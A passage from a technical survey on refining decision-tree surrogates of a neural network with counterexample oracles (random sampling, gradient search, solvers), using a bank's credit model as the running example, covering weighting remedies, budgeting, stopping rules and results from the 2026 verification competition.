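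Later work also finds that fidelity is hard to achieve, but reports more favourable results with unnatural data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that higher fidelity goes with larger gains from distillation on small datasets, though fidelity always stayed below 100 per cent. *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (2024) reports that a student can learn even from unnatural synthetic images that have not been optimised for the teacher. The method takes a set number of images from each class the teacher predicts. An oracle could similarly limit the counterexamples from each leaf, so that no leaf dominates the training data.

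### Remedies and their costs

Importance weighting corrects the shares directly. Each example gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

where *p* is the natural distribution and *q* the distribution of the training data. For the rare region in the credit example, the weight is 0.001/0.0486, or about 0.02. The 510 examples then count as roughly ten, and the learner corrects the common group first. This cancels most of the influence of the counterexamples, although 510 examples still show the region's boundary in more detail than ten would.

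A larger weight is a compromise. If each example from the region has a weight of 0.2 and all others have a weight of 1, the region makes up 1 per cent of the total weight, ten times its natural share. The bank can choose the weight according to how much the region matters. Estimating the natural share is harder. A count of ten in 10,000 records has a standard error of about three, and if the records contain no such application, the estimated weight is zero and the counterexamples have no effect. For a tree, the bank can simplify the task by estimating one weight per leaf.

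A cap on counterexamples needs no such estimate. With at most 200 from the rare region, correcting that region would remove 210 training errors, fewer than the 300 in the common group. But the right cap depends on the size of the other faults, which the bank doesn't know in advance. Dreossi and colleagues got their best results with a counterexample share of 17 per cent in two rounds and 50 per cent in the other. In the robot-learning experiments of *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024), performance on an unfamiliar task improved as the share of synthetic data rose to 90 per cent, and dropped when no real data remained. The synthetic data were not counterexamples, but the result supports keeping some real records in every round.

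Choosing counterexamples more carefully can also reduce the number needed. Dreossi and colleagues looked for patterns in the detector's errors and used them to generate 250 new scenes, which improved the detector about as much as 750 counterexamples from the other methods.

Plausibility constraints act earlier, by keeping unrealistic inputs out of the search. Restricting the search to natural distortions, as Haj Yahmed and colleagues do, also leaves fewer dimensions to search and makes validity easier to check. For solvers, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes connecting an image generator's output to the classifier's input and analysing the two as one network. In *VeriFlow* (2024), adding a model of the data changed the counterexamples from noise that the classifier confidently labelled as digits to odd but recognisable digits, and the verifiers still finished within seconds.

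The solver then has to encode the generator as well as the network, and a proof covers only inputs that the generator can produce. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that testing methods guided by the data distribution find more meaningful faults but can't provide a deterministic guarantee.

Mixing oracles spreads the counterexamples over more of the domain. If 400 of the 500 came from random sampling and 100 from a solver searching the rare region, about 387 of the random ones would fall in the common group. Correcting that group would then remove 687 training errors, compared with 123 for the rare region. But the bank has to run both oracles and choose the proportions.

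The bank can also leave the rare region out of the tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models in which readable rules handle only some of the inputs, and uses that share as a measure of transparency. The tree could cover ordinary applications and refer the rest to the network, but applicants in the rare region would then get a decision without a readable rule to explain it.

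### Disagreements outside the data

These remedies assume that disagreements on unusual inputs deserve less weight, which is disputed. Haj Yahmed and colleagues support discounting unnatural inputs, and add that compressing a network inevitably changes its output on some inputs. A small tree also loses leaves that it needs for ordinary applications.

The opposing argument is that a surrogate fitted only to familiar inputs can misrepresent the rule the network has learned. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) examines simplified versions of transformers trained on balanced parentheses and code completion. The simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar kinds of data than on new ones. Sometimes the original handled new inputs correctly and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified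 version did better. In both cases, someone who relied on the simplified version would have been wrong about what the transformer had learned.

Inputs also change after a model goes into use. Hu and colleagues (2022) compared networks with their compressed copies and found more disagreements on shifted test sets than on the original ones in 241 of 294 comparisons. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) reports that adversarial training, which prepares an explanation for unfavourable changes in the data, produced explanations far more robust to such shifts than other methods did.

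The surrogate's purpose determines which argument matters more, so the bank should choose that purpose before refinement starts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting how much error remains in an explanation. For the credit tree, this means reporting fidelity on real applications separately from fidelity over the search domain.

In the opening example, the tree that corrects the common group is more faithful as long as the rare region receives less than about 2.9 per cent of applications. A lender with a stable group of customers can expect the region to stay near 0.1 per cent. If the region consists of larger loans and the lender is about to advertise them, the region's share could soon pass 2.9 per cent. An auditor who wants to know how the network treats applicants in that region needs the other tree, however many applicants there are.

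## Combining oracles, budgeting them and deciding when to stop

Random sampling costs very little but seldom finds rare disagreements. A solver can prove that there are none, but it may need minutes for each leaf. A refinement loop can use both if it runs the solver only when cheaper oracles stop finding anything. For a bank that has its network's weights, the procedure is:

1. Draw random applications from a stated distribution and run both models on them. After a disagreement, correct the tree and start again.
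2. After a fixed number of draws without a disagreement, run a gradient search in every leaf. Use fuzzing instead if the network has no useful gradient.
3. If that finds nothing and the network is small enough, run a solver on every leaf, starting where the gradient search came closest to a disagreement.
4. After any counterexample, correct the tree and return to step 1.
5. When the oracles find nothing more or the budget runs out, check the tree with an oracle that the loop has never used.

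The leaf order in step 3 is based on an idea from *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), whose solver starts with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. This order can reveal a remaining disagreement sooner, but it doesn't shorten a complete proof, which has to cover every leaf. Beyond this ordering, a failed gradient search gives the solver little help. Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't justify discarding any part of the domain and provides no violation to guide the next split.

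### Testing before each solver call

Experiments on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks show how much this order can save. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds gradient search (PGD) to a verifier that merges a network's units into a smaller, abstract network. If a safety property holds for the abstract network, it also holds for the original. If the solver finds a violation, the verifier runs the original on the same input and, if the original behaves correctly there, separates some of the merged units and tries again. CLEVEREST runs PGD first each time, with ten starts of ten steps, and calls the solver only if PGD finds nothing.

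The main test had 90 queries, with a limit of three hours each:

| How far the verifier merges units | Solver calls per query, without and with PGD | Queries solved, without and with PGD | Mean speed-up on queries solved both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far as possible | 2.24 and 1.09 | 41 and 61 | 1.09 times |
| Until PGD finds a violation | 2.49 and 1.00 | 55 and 62 | 1.64 times |

The property held in all 90 queries, so each needed at least one solver call for the proof. PGD removed more than 90% of the other calls, and took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with 1,007 for the solver. The overall speed-up was still modest, probably because the final proof takes most of the time. With PGD and the new merging rule together, the mean time fell from 3,584 to 2,076 seconds.

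PGD helped far more when there were violations to find. On 900 robustness queries, nearly all of which had a violation, it made the verifier 29.5 times faster on average. The early rounds of a refinement loop resemble these 900 queries, and the last round resembles the 90. This fits the results of Boetius and colleagues, who usually repaired digit networks fastest when they ran a gradient falsifier first. Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the complete verifier only after training had ended.

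Later tools use gradient search in similar ways. In *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Dong and colleagues use inputs from PGD to decide when to stop merging units. Their method took 12 to 19 per cent less time than running three existing solvers on the original networks, so merging saves only a little time with a good solver.

In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report a larger gain on handwritten digits. Gradient attacks settled 40 per cent of the images, and the mean time per image fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. Avoiding solver calls on those images would explain the full drop only if they were much slower to solve than the rest. The reported times imply about 2.7 seconds each, compared with 0.23 seconds for the others. Other differences between the two set-ups may account for part of the gain.

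The 2026 verification competition gives a broader comparison. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with quick bounds, without splitting into cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, does split:

| Tasks | Violations found by SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN |
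|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 662 and 662 | 161 and 418 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 38 and 47 | 54 and 139 |
| Network against linear models (LinearizeNN) | 1 and 1 | 14 and 59 |
| Hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 0 and 45 | 11 and 14 |
| Whole regular track | 1,007 and 1,182 | 544 and 1,982 |

SuperSimple took part in fewer tasks, which lowers its totals, but it still found 85 per cent as many violations as the winner. It found only 27 per cent as many proofs. On safeNLP, whose queries resemble leaf checks, PGD found every violation, so the solver mainly contributed proofs.

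These results also help decide whether a network is small enough for step 3. α,β-CROWN answered every ACAS Xu and safeNLP query within the time limits. LinearizeNN is closer to a surrogate check, because its queries test whether a controller with four inputs stays within a tolerance of a set of linear models. Nine tools answered all 60 of these queries. But on a set of difficult image classifiers, the winner answered only 38 of 60. Since size alone is a poor guide, the bank should try the solver on two or three leaves before planning a budget around it.

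### The cost of a disagreement

To compare oracles, the bank can divide the time each one takes, including failed runs, by the number of distinct disagreements it finds. Two disagreements are distinct if correcting the tree for one leaves the other in place. If 60 gradient starts end in the same corner of a leaf and one split corrects them all, they count as one disagreement. Seconds are the best unit when a solver is involved, but for a rented model that charges by the query, it is better to count network evaluations instead of time.

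Suppose the bank's computer runs 100,000 evaluations a second, a gradient step takes as long as three evaluations, and the tree has 32 leaves:

| Search | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A million random draws | 1,000,000 | 10 s |
| 100 gradient starts of 50 steps, one leaf | 15,000 | 0.15 s |
| The same search in all 32 leaves | 480,000 | 4.8 s |
| Solver with a 60-second limit, all 32 leaves | – | Up to 32 min |

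If the gradient search finds one distinct disagreement in each of ten leaves, it uses 48,000 evaluations per disagreement, or about half a second. Random sampling needs fewer evaluations as long as more than one draw in 48,000 is a disagreement. The bank can therefore switch to gradient search after 48,000 draws without a disagreement, and save the million draws for the end, when it needs them to support a claim.

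In the 32 minutes the solver took to find a single disagreement, random sampling could have made 192 million draws. Sampling would have been the faster way to find any fault more common than one in 192 million draws. The solver is worth running mainly for proofs and for extremely rare faults.

Running the solver on all the leaves in every round could take almost 27 hours over 50 rounds. In the staged procedure, sampling and gradient search take at most 12 minutes in total, even with a million draws in every round. The first solver run takes at most another 32 minutes. If the solver finds a counterexample and the learner splits only that leaf, checking the two new leaves takes at most two minutes. With ten such corrections, the whole loop takes just over an hour.

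On a rented model that answers ten queries a second, a million draws would take 28 hours, while the standard test with 300 draws takes 30 seconds.

### Stopping rules and permitted claims

What the bank may claim depends on which search ended without a disagreement:

| Result | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| No disagreement in *m* new random draws | With 95 per cent confidence, the disagreement rate under the sampling distribution is below 3/*m* |
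| Gradient search or fuzzing found none | This search, with these settings, found no disagreement |
| The solver proved every leaf | Network and tree agree throughout the search domain, provided the solver and the encoding are correct |
| The solver timed out on some leaves | Network and tree agree in the proved leaves; the others are undecided |

A million clean draws put the rate below 0.0003 per cent. This applies to one test, not to a whole loop of them.

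A gradient search that finds nothing can be strong evidence that no counterexample exists, as on safeNLP, or worthless, as on SoundnessBench. The bank can check which case is closer to its own by running gradient search on the leaves where the solver found a disagreement and counting how often it finds one too. Some tools report that a property holds after only searching for counterexamples, without proving that there are none. SobolBox, another competition entry, does this by sampling and optimising a network's outputs. All 59 such reports on LinearizeNN were right, but the tool's own description calls them "high-confidence but unsound".

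Sampling can partly cover the leaves on which the solver times out. Suppose the solver proves 29 of the 32 leaves and times out on the other three, which receive 4 per cent of applications. If 300 random draws inside those three leaves contain no disagreement, the rate there is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so the overall rate is below 0.04 per cent. Sampling from all applications would need about 7,500 draws for the same bound. Mangal, Nori and Orso propose this kind of combination in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, a short position paper without experiments, because rare violations otherwise require too many samples.

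A claim should also come with a statement of what it leaves out. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) sets a good example by listing what it does not claim, such as correctness outside the chosen domain or verification of the whole language model. In one method, it fits a small ReLU network to part of a transformer and uses a solver to check whether a readable program matches that network. Agreement on a dataset did not establish a match. In one counterexample, the program gave a double quotation mark where both the transformer part and the small network gave a single one. Even a successful proof of this kind may apply only to the small network.

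### A final check with an unused oracle

A loop stops when its own oracles find no more disagreements, so they should be expected to find none in the finished tree. The remaining disagreements are the ones those oracles tend to miss. In the experiments on recurrent networks, guided testing took seconds to refute automata that two other oracles had accepted.

Even a complete solver needs this check, because it may have bugs. In the CLEVEREST experiments, the version without PGD wrongly reported that 28 abstract networks had no violation. Networks with both very small and very large weights triggered the bug. PGD found violations in these networks, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed the errors with another complete solver. The bug accounts for 28 of the 49 queries that this version failed to solve, so speed was not PGD's only advantage in that comparison.

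If the loop used sampling and gradient search, the bank can use fuzzing or a solver for the final check. If the loop used a solver, a second solver for the final check should not share code with the first. SuperSimple, for example, computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in the library could affect both. Real applications held back from the loop are a useful final check for any loop that drew synthetic ones. If the final check finds a disagreement and the bank corrects the tree, the oracle used for that check has become part of the loop, and the next check needs another oracle or new random draws.

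### Signs that the loop is failing

Near-duplicate counterexamples are easy to miss because the total number of finds stays high. The sign is a rise in the budget used per distinct disagreement. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) excludes a small region around each counterexample before running the verifier again. In its example, a feature with the value 0.5 must next be below 0.4999 or above 0.5001. For incomes from $50,000 to $150,000, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this would rule out only $10 on either side, so a credit tree needs wider exclusions. The bank must remove these exclusions before the final proof, or the proof won't cover the excluded applications.

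Corrections can also shift the tree's disagreements with the network to other applications instead of making them rarer. To detect this, the bank can run every new tree on the same 10,000 random applications and record which ones it gets wrong. If each tree gets about 300 wrong, but they are mostly different applications each round, the corrections are causing new errors elsewhere. The tree probably has too few leaves, and more counterexamples won't help.

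The tree's fidelity on natural data may fall even as it improves on the counterexamples the oracle finds. The bank should therefore measure fidelity every round on real applications kept out of training, and keep the best tree, which may not be the last. Choosing the best of 50 trees on the same records tends to favour trees that scored well by chance, so the bank should measure the fidelity it publishes on a separate set of records.

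Some counterexamples no longer hold when the bank reruns them. A few such failures near the decision boundary are normal, but many suggest an encoding error, such as a feature scaled differently in the solver and the deployed network. The 2026 competition tightened its rules for these cases. A counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly, because a tolerance could create a violation that the original problem doesn't have. Ladner and colleagues then rerun it with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. A refinement loop could set such borderline counterexamples aside instead of training on them.

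Finally, the loop may never end. If the learner keeps splitting the same leaf at thresholds ever closer together, such as $38,000, $37,500 and $37,250, a small tolerance will stop it. If the tree can't represent the boundary, the bank can stop refining that leaf. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a decision tree that learns from a language model's answers and grows deeper only where its predictions differ from them. If the predictions on a path keep differing from the model's answers, the tree sends those cases to the model. A credit tree could refer such a leaf's applications to the network in the same way, and the bank should then report how many there are.

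### Choosing the oracles

The choice depends on access to the network, its size, the type of surrogate and the claim the user wants to make. "Solver-sized" means that trial solver runs finish within the time limit:

| Access | Network | Surrogate | Aim or claim | Oracles, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Any size | Any | Bound on the disagreement rate | Random draws, new in every round |
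| Labels and scores | Any size | Tree or rule list | Correct rare disagreements | Random draws, then estimated gradients or fuzzing guided by scores |
| All weights | Too large for a solver | Tree or rule list | Correct rare disagreements | Random draws, then gradient search in each leaf |
| All weights | Solver-sized | Tree or rule list | Proof over the search domain | Random draws, gradient search, then a solver on each leaf |
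| All weights | Small and binarized | Tree on yes/no inputs | Exact fidelity on a region | Random draws, then a decision diagram |
| All weights | Any size | Random forest | Correct rare disagreements | Random draws, then fuzzing or gradient search on a smoothed forest |
| All weights | Solver-sized | Compressed copy | Proof within a tolerance | Fuzzing, then differential verification |
| Labels only | Recurrent, any size | Automaton | Find missing states | Random words, then tests guided by the automaton |
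| All weights | Language model | Circuit | Find failures on one task | Sampled prompts, then token substitution or prompts proposed by a language model |
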